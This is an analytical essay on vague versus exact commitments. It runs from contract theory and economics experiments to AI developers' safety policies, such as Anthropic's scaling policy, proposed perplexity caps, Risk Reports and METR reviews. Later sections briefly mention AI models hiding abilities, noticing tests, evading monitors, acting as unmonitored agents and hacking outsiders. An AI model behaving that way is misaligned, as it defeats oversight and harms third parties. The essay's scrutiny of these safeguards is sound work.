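Under the exact measure, a seller that neglects the business has a 25 percent chance of getting the full $100 million because the measure misses the decline. Otherwise the two sides renegotiate to $50 million, so the seller averages $62.5 million and has no reason to spend. The buyer can foresee this and won't agree to pay $100 million.

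Under the vague clause, a neglectful seller would have to sue to get the full price. It would have a 40 percent chance of winning $60 million more than the business is now worth to it, an average gain of $24 million. A trial costs each side $25 million, so the seller accepts $50 million instead of suing. Spending the money is now the better choice. A court is less accurate than the exact measure and far more expensive, but in this example the parties don't need to go to court.

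If a trial cost each side only $20 million, the neglectful seller's threat to sue would be believable and the clause would fail. If a trial were too expensive, an honest seller couldn't afford to sue a buyer who walked away without cause. Choi and Triantis therefore claim only that vague clauses work better within a range of trial costs.

A vague escape clause can also help a seller show that its business is sound. In a second example, if the seller's offer contains only a price of $100 million, the buyer has to reject it four times in five to discourage sellers of worse businesses from asking for the same price. Adding an exact escape clause reduces this to one time in five. With a vague clause, the buyer can always accept, because the seller of a worse business couldn't afford to enforce the deal.

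These examples use convenient numbers, and they don't show that lawyers write vague clauses for this reason. Lawyers may copy the usual wording, or the bankers may want the deal signed before anyone argues about details. The clauses do affect bargaining, though. By 2010 no buyer had persuaded Delaware's courts, which hear many of these disputes, that a material adverse change had occurred. But after the private equity firm Lone Star invoked such a clause in 2007, it cut the price it paid for a mortgage lender from about $400 million to $295 million.

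The vague clause works in a takeover because the seller knows the truth and has to pay to press its claim. With a voluntary safety promise, the AI developer knows the truth but its critics would have to pay to press a complaint, so the expense discourages sound complaints as well as weak ones.

A promise could instead put the expense on the developer. For example, the developer might have to convince an outside panel, in a slow and costly review, before restarting a halted model. If the review cost enough compared with what the developer would gain by restarting, a developer that expected to fail would have little reason to apply, even if the panel often made mistakes.

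### Promises kept for the sake of the relationship

Many business agreements never reach a court. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, analyze informal agreements that people keep because they value their future dealings. Keeping a promise for this reason is called relational enforcement. They mention a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and its union that still had important gaps, which informal agreements covered. Such agreements can depend on things that both parties can see but couldn't prove to a judge.

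Suppose a company gains G at once by breaking a promise, but loses a relationship worth V a year to it. If d is the weight it gives to next year compared with this year, the future relationship is worth Vd + Vd² + Vd³ and so on, which adds up to V × d/(1 − d). The company keeps its promise if

G ≤ V × d/(1 − d).

With V = 5 and d = 0.9, the relationship is worth 45, so the company will forgo a gain of 30 to keep its promise. With d = 0.7, the relationship is worth only about 11.7, and the company breaks its promise. The company keeps its promise only when d is above about 0.86.

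The weight on the future, d, depends on both the company's patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. If a company discounts next year by only 5 percent but sees a 20 percent chance each year that the relationship will end anyway, its d is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The relationship is then worth about 15.8, which isn't enough.

The value V also includes only what the relationship is worth beyond the next best alternative. If a supplier is worth 12 a year and a replacement would be worth 7, V is 5. If a better replacement worth 10 becomes available, V falls to 2. Even at d = 0.9, the relationship is then worth only 18, and the promise fails even though the supplier is as good as before.

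Informal agreements don't require vague wording. Baker and colleagues avoid the common term "implicit contracts" because it could suggest vagueness, and the parties often need to understand the agreement clearly. Levin (2003) found that the best informal agreement can be as simple as a fixed bonus for performance above a certain level and nothing below it.

Vague wording weakens relational enforcement just as it weakens hand-tying. If a partner would recognize only 30 percent of breaches, the company's expected loss from a breach is only 13.5 of the 45, even at d = 0.9, so it breaches to gain 30.

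### Open bonuses in the laboratory

Fehr, Klein and Schmidt (2007), in *Fairness and Contract Design*, found that unenforceable promises may work even between strangers. Students in Munich played employers and workers for ten rounds, with a new partner each time, so nobody had a relationship to protect. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort was worth 10 tokens to the employer, while the worker's cost rose from 0 tokens at level 1 to 20 at level 10.

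An employer could offer an exact incentive contract that set a required effort and a fine of up to 13 tokens for falling short. Offering this contract cost the employer 10 tokens, and the check on the worker's effort succeeded only a third of the time. The expected fine was at most about 4.3 tokens, enough to make a selfish worker supply 4 units of effort. The employer could instead offer a wage and announce a bonus for good work, then decide later whether to pay it. If everyone were selfish, no employer would pay the bonus and no worker would make an effort.

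Employers chose the bonus contract in 202 of 230 offers. Average effort was usually above 5 under the bonus contract, compared with between 2 and 3 under the exact one. Fehr and colleagues report that employers earned an average of 27 tokens from bonus contracts and lost an average of 9 from exact ones. Many employers broke their word, but enough paid bonuses that effort was worthwhile. The average bonus was 10.4 tokens, and it approached 30 for the hardest workers.

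The exact contracts did badly partly because employers designed them badly. Only 5 of the 28 set a required effort that the fine could enforce. But bonus contracts earned about three times as much as even the well-designed exact contracts in a separate set of sessions.

Employers in those separate sessions couldn't offer a bonus, so they could either choose the exact contract or pay a generous wage up front and hope for effort in return. Exact contracts made up 69 percent of the 195 offers, and more than 80 percent in each of the last three rounds. Employers who paid more than 20 tokens up front under a contract with no fine lost an average of 6.4 tokens. Fehr and colleagues conclude that the person with less at stake should be the first to trust.

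People who rely on AI developers' promises have often done their part first. A researcher accepts the job, or a government holds off on regulation, and the developer is supposed to act cautiously afterward. A government would come closer to the successful bonus contract if it withheld something the developer wanted, such as a large public contract, until the developer had finished the safety work.

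The bonus contracts were also precise. The employer announced an exact bonus for an exact level of effort, and each side could see what the other had done. The experiment therefore supports using clear promises that no court can enforce, but not promises that nobody can interpret.

### Whether control discourages effort

Exact requirements might do harm by signaling distrust. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). A worker received 120 points and could give some to an employer, who got two points for each one given. Before the worker decided, the employer could require at least 10 points or leave the amount open. Workers gave an average of 23 points when the employer set no minimum and 17.5 when the employer set one.

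Later results were weaker. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. Some workers again gave less when controlled, but usually not by enough to offset the extra amount that the minimum forced selfish workers to give.

It isn't clear how far this applies to companies. A safety researcher may resent a checklist and stop looking for problems that aren't on it, but a company's board probably cares more about costs than about feeling trusted. The original result shows only that a low minimum can backfire with people who would otherwise have been generous, so an outsider who can't tell whether a developer is generous may reasonably want the minimum anyway.

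### Who could hold an AI developer to an open promise

Relational enforcement works only when an identifiable partner can see what the company does, expects to deal with it for a long time and can credibly threaten to leave. Among AI developers' promises, routine ones such as testing each new model come closest to meeting these conditions because the company has to keep them repeatedly. A promise to halt training is much harder to enforce this way. The company may face that choice only once, when the gain from continuing is unusually large. If it also believes that the winner of the race will dominate the industry, it may care little how its present partners would respond.

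Governments are identifiable partners that can offer or withhold a great deal, and they can demand access that other outsiders lack. But officials change jobs and lose elections, and a new minister may disregard a predecessor's informal understanding with a developer. Exact wording at least gives the new minister something to hold the developer to. A government that fears falling behind a foreign rival may also need the developer too much to punish it.

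Customers can leave more easily, since several developers sell similar models. This gives some force to promises that protect customers, such as OpenAI's promise not to train on business customers' data by default. It gives much less force to a promise to halt, because customers can't see most of what happens in training, and much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. A bank might even leave a supplier that kept such a promise, because the supplier's models had stopped improving.

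Staff can see more than anyone else, and many could find another job quickly. But a company can break a promise to a small team and keep everyone else's goodwill. With d = 0.9, a team worth 2 a year to the company can deter it from breaking a promise only if it would gain 18 or less by doing so. If colleagues worth another 8 a year would leave with the team, the limit rises to 90. OpenAI's Superalignment team apparently lacked that wider support.

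Staff may also misjudge how much the company needs them. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) analyzes a case where the worker can't see the employer's alternatives. An employer with the bargaining power has a reason to understate those alternatives so that the worker trusts its promises, and then to break those promises. Similarly, a developer that could replace much of a safety team with AI systems might prefer not to say so.

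The public has the weakest position. Many of the people a dangerous model could harm have never dealt with the developer, so they can't take their business elsewhere, and they can see little of what it does. They have to rely on officials, employees or courts, who can't do much unless the promise is clear enough to show when the company has broken it.

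## The case that looser safety commitments work better

An exact promise makes it easier for outsiders to catch a company breaking its word, but it can also lead the company to do the wrong thing or keep quiet about what it knows. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that policies many people find "frustratingly vague" can have a huge effect. He has a stake in defending the rewrite, but readers can judge most of his arguments without trusting him.

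### Thresholds that nobody wants to declare

Anthropic's leaders thought the company might reach its higher thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required safeguards by then. Declaring that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would therefore have meant pausing or slowing down sharply. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he thinks the pressure was bad for its judgment. Williams and Freund list this incentive among the company's reasons for changing the policy.

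A harsher rule can produce a much later warning. Suppose a developer loses 80 if it stays silent about a threshold it has crossed. If declaring the crossing means a pause and a loss of 60, the developer will stay silent until it is more than 75 percent sure. If declaring means only some extra reporting and a loss of 4, it will speak up once it is more than 5 percent sure.

Anthropic's record fits this pattern. In May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons without being sure that its model needed them, and those safeguards were manageable. Karnofsky felt the pressure over the later thresholds, which would have required far more burdensome safeguards.

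But an early warning does little good if nothing follows it, and the developer that speaks up at 5 percent keeps training. Mowshowitz relays a sharper objection from a commenter called aysja, who argues that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure capabilities when the result might trigger a pause, its experiment in self-governance has failed. On this view, someone else should do the measuring. An outside evaluator wouldn't lose 60 by declaring a crossing, at least if the developer didn't choose and pay the evaluator.

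An outsider would still face ambiguous evidence like Anthropic's on biological weapons, which Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". He fears that a company that paused on such evidence would seem to be crying wolf. A series of smaller consequences might work better than one large one. If the developer in the example lost 20 at the first step, it would speak up at 25 percent, and doing so would trigger that step.

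### The dispute over capping perplexity

Exact limits also require a metric, which developers may learn to game or outgrow. OpenAI and Anthropic argued about this in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a 1-in-10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower number. Pachocki suggested common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

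On November 30 Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal had an exact unit of measurement but left almost everything else open, including the first limit, who would check compliance and what the penalty would be.

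Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit.

First, perplexity reflects only pretraining and misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about equal perplexity but overall capability scores of 127 and 149. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, adds that GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, so a cap based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

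Kaplan also thinks developers could raise a model's perplexity without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any word containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. A subtler change could also work. If a model with a perplexity of 10 learned to give the correct word a one-in-a-trillion chance in one case out of every hundred, its perplexity would rise to about 12.9, although it would predict the other 99 words as well as before. If the rule forbade going below 12, the developer would have room to keep training.

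The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

This is a strong case against relying on perplexity alone, but Pachocki hadn't proposed that and had himself listed the neglect of later training as a problem. Kaplan wants developers to track three more things: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual danger but harder to define. Anthropic had to reword its threshold for research speed within two months of publishing it.

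Larsen and colleagues think perplexity is easy enough to game that someone competent would need to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. But they consider the cap harder to game than the looser alternative, a promise to write a convincing safety case. They would adopt the cap if a reasonable third party judged compliance, and would amend it as people found ways around it.

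They also worry that developers could keep discovering better training methods that the cap stopped them from using, and that capabilities might then jump when someone lifted or broke the cap. But they think nearly every plan for slowing AI has a version of this problem. Gaming seems to be a good reason to have auditors and regular amendments, but a poor reason to replace a numerical limit with looser wording.

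### Committing to the wrong safeguard

A company that specifies a safeguard years ahead may put its effort in the wrong place. Karnofsky's example is the security standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025. In practice, the company concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Cutting the rate from a billion bytes a second to a million, for example, could lengthen the theft of a two-terabyte model from about 33 minutes to 23 days.

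Karnofsky thinks the limits were a fairly good bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. He no longer finds it obvious that protecting weights should come first, and he accepts some blame for emphasizing it.

But the standard was also unclear, which makes it a poor example of too much precision. People disagreed about whether it required Anthropic to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access to the weights. Karnofsky considers that goal unrealistic in the time available, and thinks Anthropic would probably have met the standard without limiting the flow of data if such employees were excluded. Anthropic didn't exclude them until the month it activated the standard. If it had settled the question a year earlier, it might have chosen its security work more sensibly.

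A company can partly avoid the problem by specifying what a safeguard must achieve and letting its engineers choose the method. For example, it could promise that an outside team given a month would fail to steal a decoy file standing in for its model weights. This wouldn't help if preventing weight theft was the wrong priority, so the promise should also include a date for reconsidering it.

### Whether talk changes conduct

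In 2013 the communication scholars Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that a gap between a company's words and its actions on social responsibility isn't necessarily bad. They called statements of ideals that a company hasn't yet reached "aspirational talk", and thought such talk could help the company improve. Nils Brunsson, by contrast, had expected talk of caution to make incautious action easier.

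Karnofsky offers some evidence for the hopeful view. Anthropic needed help from busy people in many departments to make its models resist jailbreaks that might help someone build a weapon, and those people disagreed about what was dangerous. He thinks a public goal with the leadership's support got them to cooperate, and that Anthropic wouldn't have reached the same level of protection without something like its policy. The company also published a report on these safeguards. When staff later considered changing them, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

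This is one insider's account, and Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth all the effort. The old policy also required the protections before the model could be released. He believes the public goal mattered more than the threat of having to stop, but Anthropic had both, so its experience can't show which mattered more.

Evidence from other cases is discouraging. OpenAI didn't give its Superalignment team the computing power it had pledged, and chemical companies that adopted Responsible Care's principles cut their emissions more slowly than nonmembers did.

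Anthropic's higher safety standards, which it had left abstract, didn't motivate the company much either. Karnofsky recalls that it could either try long shots or improve security gradually and hope it had more time. He concludes that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner goes faster chasing a personal record than a world record. That is a good argument for realistic goals and milder penalties, but not for loose wording, since a personal record is an exact time.

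### Punishing missed targets

If a developer publishes ten dated targets and meets eight, critics can write about the two it missed, but a rival that publishes none avoids that criticism. Karnofsky thinks people who treat any weakening of a policy as dishonorable make companies afraid to admit mistakes. He would rather people judged each change on its merits. Research on investor lawsuits gives this some support, since companies told investors less after being sued.

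Disclosing less can also hurt companies, as it did when their shares fell after they stopped issuing quarterly forecasts. In California, large AI developers can't withdraw their safety frameworks altogether, but they can remove the targets. Critics could discourage that by judging a company more harshly for having no target than for failing to meet one.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging changes on their merits, because the company knows more than they do and chooses when to act. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that a developer hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can rewrite the condition whenever it likes. The commenter thinks the real condition was whether Anthropic's leaders believed pausing was a good idea.

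Mowshowitz would accept the word "commitment" if companies at least had to follow a slower, clear procedure to change one. A company could promise, for instance, to publish any change that weakened its policy, with reasons, 90 days before the change took effect. The company could still correct mistakes, but it couldn't weaken a rule as soon as the rule became inconvenient.

### Discretion under commercial pressure

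Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic is also evidence against giving the company more discretion. If staff felt pushed to conclude that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, they will presumably feel the same push when they decide whether the case for releasing it is a "strong argument", because a delay would lose the same sales under either policy. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least ask whether the threshold finding was true, but they will find it harder to show that an argument wasn't strong.

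Looser policies also suit companies that care less about safety. Karnofsky concedes that flexibility to do the right thing includes "flexibility to do nothing". He doesn't expect any frontier developer to pause for long because of a voluntary policy, so he thinks little is lost by admitting it. He hopes outsiders will compare what companies publish and embarrass the worst ones. He says the amount of pressure this creates will depend on how worried people are about AI.

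Mowshowitz worries that a company with no plan to pause may lose the practical ability to do so, and he thinks developers should firmly commit to keeping it. For example, a developer could promise to stop a large training run within 48 hours, as a drill, twice a year. The promise would be exact, and it would give nobody a reason to hide a test result, because it would apply regardless of what the models could do.

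### Open goals with exact reporting duties

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic tries to combine flexible goals with fixed reporting duties. It publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, describes them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to grade its progress openly. It must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains its decisions to go ahead. According to Williams and Freund, a third party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

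The table shows four goals from the first roadmap, with the dates that Mowshowitz lists.

| Target date | Goal | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | Publish a policy roadmap for governments | Whether it exists |
| January 1, 2027 | Find flaws in its own systems better than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws | What each group found, if Anthropic publishes both sets of results |
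| January 1, 2027 | Move toward an "eyes on everything" state for internal development | Very little, since almost any step would count |
| July 1, 2027 | Improve security across the board | Each of the detailed measures listed under the goal |

The best evidence for this approach is that companies seem to have carried out more of their planned share buybacks after the 2004 disclosure rule. A nonbinding safety goal could work the same way, as long as readers can tell whether the company has met it.

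Anthropic still assesses itself and decides what to leave out of its reports. Under the February version, an outsider had to review a Risk Report only if it covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. The company says there are too few established organizations to require more outside review. Williams and Freund reply that a promise to work with such organizations would encourage people to set them up.

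If the approach works, Anthropic should report its own failures before anyone else finds them, and it shouldn't often soften a goal just before the deadline. Outside graders could test its candor by scoring the same goals without seeing its grades. If Anthropic said it had met 18 of 20 goals, an outside count of 17 would suggest that self-grading is fairly harmless, while a count of 11 would suggest that it is publicity. The reports should also sometimes change what the company does, such as delaying a model or moving staff to a neglected problem.

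Karnofsky's argument implies that a company will announce sooner that it has crossed a threshold once doing so is less burdensome. Anthropic's early announcement in November that it had met its threshold for AI research fits this prediction. But Anthropic made it in a securities filing shortly before its share sale, and some investors may have seen the news as a reason to buy. An announcement that its safeguards against biological weapons had fallen short would be better evidence for his argument, especially if Anthropic made it before an outside evaluator did.

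## Telling honest uncertainty from strategic vagueness

The same vague promise can come from a safety team that doesn't know which number to use or from a lawyer who knows the number and doesn't want to publish it. If readers can infer the motive at all, it is from patterns, such as which parts of a document are vague and how those parts change between versions.

The tests below work best on text that one company controls. In a joint pledge, vague wording may reflect only what the least willing signer would accept.

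### Six questions about a loose passage

| Question | If the author is honestly unsure | If the looseness is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the text loose? | Where the science is unsettled | Where keeping an exact promise would be expensive |
| Does it tighten as knowledge grows? | Usually | It stays as it was, or loosens |
| Does it give a range, a probability or a date for deciding? | Often at least one | Rarely, since critics could quote any of them later |
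| Is the company exact on comparable matters? | No, if it knows equally little about them | Yes, if being exact about them is cheap |
| Which way do revisions run? | Both ways | Mostly toward easier duties |
| Does the company say what would change its mind? | Yes | No, or only in terms that it judges itself |

Unsettled science and expensive compliance often occur together, so the most useful cases are those where only one is present. Nobody knows exactly which test score marks real danger, and halting would be expensive, so a company might leave out the score for either reason. But uncertainty is a poor explanation for OpenAI's failure to set a minimum amount of computing power for the Superalignment team's first year, since the company knew how much it had. Accounting researchers similarly separated uncertainty from incentives by studying executives who were about to buy shares and so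 had a reason to be exact about bad news.

Learning more doesn't always let a company write more exactly. Anthropic found that its biological tests settled less than it had hoped, and an honest author might well loosen a threshold that relied on them. Readers can fairly judge the wording by whether it reflects what the company has learned.

A safety team may have no probability in mind, as Lipman's work on vague language suggests, but anyone can set a date. A company can write "We don't know the right score yet. We will publish one by June 1 or explain why we can't" without knowing any of the science, so a missing date is more suspicious than a missing number.

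Some companies write everything vaguely, so comparing a vague passage with others by the same company helps to rule out house style. But the passages have to be about equally hard to make precise. Any company can set an exact publication date for a report, so doing that doesn't show that it could have set an exact danger threshold.

If honest revisions were equally likely to make a duty stricter or easier, five easier ones in a row would happen about 3 percent of the time. Real revisions don't follow those odds, though. A company that started with wildly ambitious promises would honestly loosen several of them as it learned what they involved. Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, so critics at least know what kind of revision to look for.

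The last question is whether the company has said what evidence would count against it. A developer might write, for example, that it would raise its risk rating if an outside team got a model past its monitors more than once in 20 attempts. If it promises only to "reassess if circumstances change", it can keep the same rating whatever the outside team finds.

### How much one answer should count

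Suppose an outsider thinks a vague passage is equally likely to be strategic or honest, and then notices that it gives no date for a decision. Suppose also that 60 percent of strategic passages and 20 percent of honest ones lack such a date. Among 100 passages of each kind, 60 strategic ones and 20 honest ones would lack a date. So 60 of the 80 passages without a date, or 75 percent, would be strategic.

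Bayes' rule gives the same answer by multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the two percentages:

1 × (0.60 / 0.20) = 3, or odds of 3 to 1.

If the date is there, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.80, and the chance that the passage is strategic falls from 50 to 33 percent.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for safety frameworks. If honest authors left out the date 40 percent of the time, a missing date would raise the probability of strategic vagueness only to 60 percent. The starting estimate also matters, since someone who initially thought one passage in five was strategic would end at 43 percent instead of 75.

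Multiplying the results of several tests works only if the tests are independent. Starting from even odds, two independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 3 would give odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent, that the vagueness is strategic, and three would give 96 percent. But suppose a nervous lawyer strikes out every date, every range and every statement of what would change the company's mind. An honest company with that lawyer fails three tests for one reason, so an outsider who multiplies the results is mostly counting the lawyer's caution three times.

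The outsider has to weigh the second observation by how likely it was given the first. If 90 percent of strategic passages that lack a date also lack a range, and 80 percent of honest ones do, the second likelihood ratio is only 1.125. The odds of the strategic reading rise from 3 to about 3.4, and its probability from 75 to 77 percent.

Evidence from another source is more useful than rereading a company's framework, because the lawyer who edits the framework has much less influence over what an outside evaluator finds in the company's files.

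### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Companies' excuse for leaving out ranges and probabilities is that people punish candor. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested a version of this claim in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They studied 5,780 people across five experiments, including one with a national sample and one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal warning that it was uncertain.

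People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a range. This weakens the reasoning of a company that hedges in words because it fears that numbers would reduce trust.

The excuse still has some merit, however. The experiments mostly concerned ordinary statistics, and the people reading them weren't deciding whether to buy shares or file a lawsuit. A developer that put the chance of a catastrophe at "2 to 10 percent" would worry much more about admitting to a risk that high than about the width of the range. The study suggests that admitting uncertainty does little harm to those who do it, but it can't show that the same is true of admitting danger.

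### A threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed enough in a few months to be a good test case. In February 2026 Anthropic defined it in one sentence, which it called a "working operationalization". By July, models could also cross the threshold without doubling the pace of progress, if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five.

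Anthropic now explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, which gives an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

The July wording is clearly tighter, and it makes the threshold harder to reach in some ways and easier in others. Progress has to be twice as fast as the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest sustained pace it has seen without that help, whichever is higher. But it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed when it expects a doubling, before it observes one.

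The remaining vague claims mostly concern things that are hard to measure. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August 12 to October 29. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. One index of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about how difficult the tasks were.

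METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure about it. So an honest author could hardly have written a much more precise rule about what caused the acceleration.

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

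On a charitable reading, the public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, and Anthropic cut the details to keep rivals from learning how to go faster. Anthropic gave METR a similar reason for redacting most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

But it's hard to see how the words "possibly more than 2" would help a rival build anything. Anthropic had written down its uncertainty and published only the more certain part of what it wrote. It also had a reason to leave the uncertainty out, since crossing the threshold can trigger a compulsory outside review. However, METR was already working inside the company when the report came out, so Anthropic can't have been trying very hard to avoid scrutiny.

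The threshold itself looks like honest uncertainty (perhaps 85 percent confidence). The August sentence looks more strategic than honest, but confidence in that reading is lower, about 65 percent, because a writer simply summarizing a long report might also have dropped the qualification.

### A duty to keep safeguards "equally or more robust"

Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons or replace them with measures that are "equally or more robust". These protections include classifiers, which are programs that screen what people ask a model and what it answers. The new classifiers must be at least as robust as the company's first generation.

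That gives the promise a fixed point of comparison, which is better than "strong safeguards", but it still doesn't specify how to measure robustness. Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers against the same set of attacks and publish the share each one blocked, without publishing the attacks. The wording of this duty was the same in July as in February, despite five more months of experience.

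The same policy is exact about other things. A Risk Report must describe the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, and at least 200 employees must get the unredacted version. These duties are easy to meet, while the more demanding one is vague, which is what a strategic author would produce. But these duties are also much easier to write precisely, so the comparison deserves only a little weight.

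*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's report, gives evidence of how the duty worked in practice. It describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic hadn't noticed earlier. When the company disclosed the gap, it also raised its past risk rating for these weapons. Anthropic can't have chosen its words to hide a gap it didn't know about, and a company that cared mainly about appearances would have been tempted to leave the old rating alone.

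Anthropic's policy also allows it to depart from the safeguards described in a Risk Report and "track and report" the change, generally in the next report, which may be six months away. This is reasonable for small changes, but for a lapse in the protections against biological weapons, a deadline in days would be more reassuring, and Anthropic could set one without any new science.

The case for honest uncertainty is fairly strong here. Attackers adapt, so a test that Anthropic fixed in 2025 could be nearly useless by 2027, and a company held to the old test might focus on passing it. The safeguards also presumably lose the company some customers, since the filters refuse some legitimate biologists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists Anthropic's strong biological safeguards among the decisions that hurt it commercially, though he has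 an interest in describing them that way.

The evidence doesn't settle the motive, but honest uncertainty seems slightly more likely than strategic vagueness, at perhaps 55 or 60 percent, mainly because of the disclosure. A published comparison with the original classifiers would raise that estimate considerably, and replacing "equally or more robust" with "appropriate" in a later version would lower it.

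### "Low" risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the danger from its models' misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. The main claims behind the rating also state likelihood in words, such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely". A reader could take "low" to mean one chance in 50 or one in 5,000.

The risk ratings have risen, which is inconvenient for the company. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used almost the same words, and another kept "very low" but added that the risk was higher than before. In August the rating became "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity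 incidents.

Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or might notice more often that they are being tested. It also disclosed mistakes, several of which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted "low" to sound comforting would probably have left much of this out.

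In October, three outside researchers from METR reviewed the company's case for the rating. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also concluded, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

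They also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The withheld examples are weaker evidence of motive than they seem. A company hiding its embarrassments would withhold them, but so would an honest company that didn't want to show attackers, or its own models, where the monitoring fails. If 80 percent of strategic companies and 60 percent of honest ones would have withheld such examples, the withholding raises the probability that a company is strategic from 50 percent to only 57 percent. A better way to tell the two apart is to check whether the company corrected the impression in general terms. It could write, "The examples we can't publish are worse than the ones we can," without giving away any method. Anthropic did list important limitations of its monitoring, yet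 the examples still changed the reviewers' opinion.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions during the company's review process. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing such a critical review to be published, though blocking it might have brought worse publicity.

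Anthropic has been too confident before. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Mowshowitz also relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later walked the letter back. Amodei agreed the company could have handled it better.

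Anthropic probably believes the risk is "low" and is truly uncertain how to put a number on it. This reading seems about 70 percent likely, and it is less certain than the verdict on the research threshold because so much of the relevant evidence is private. Calling the impression given of the monitoring either strategic or honest would be close to a guess.

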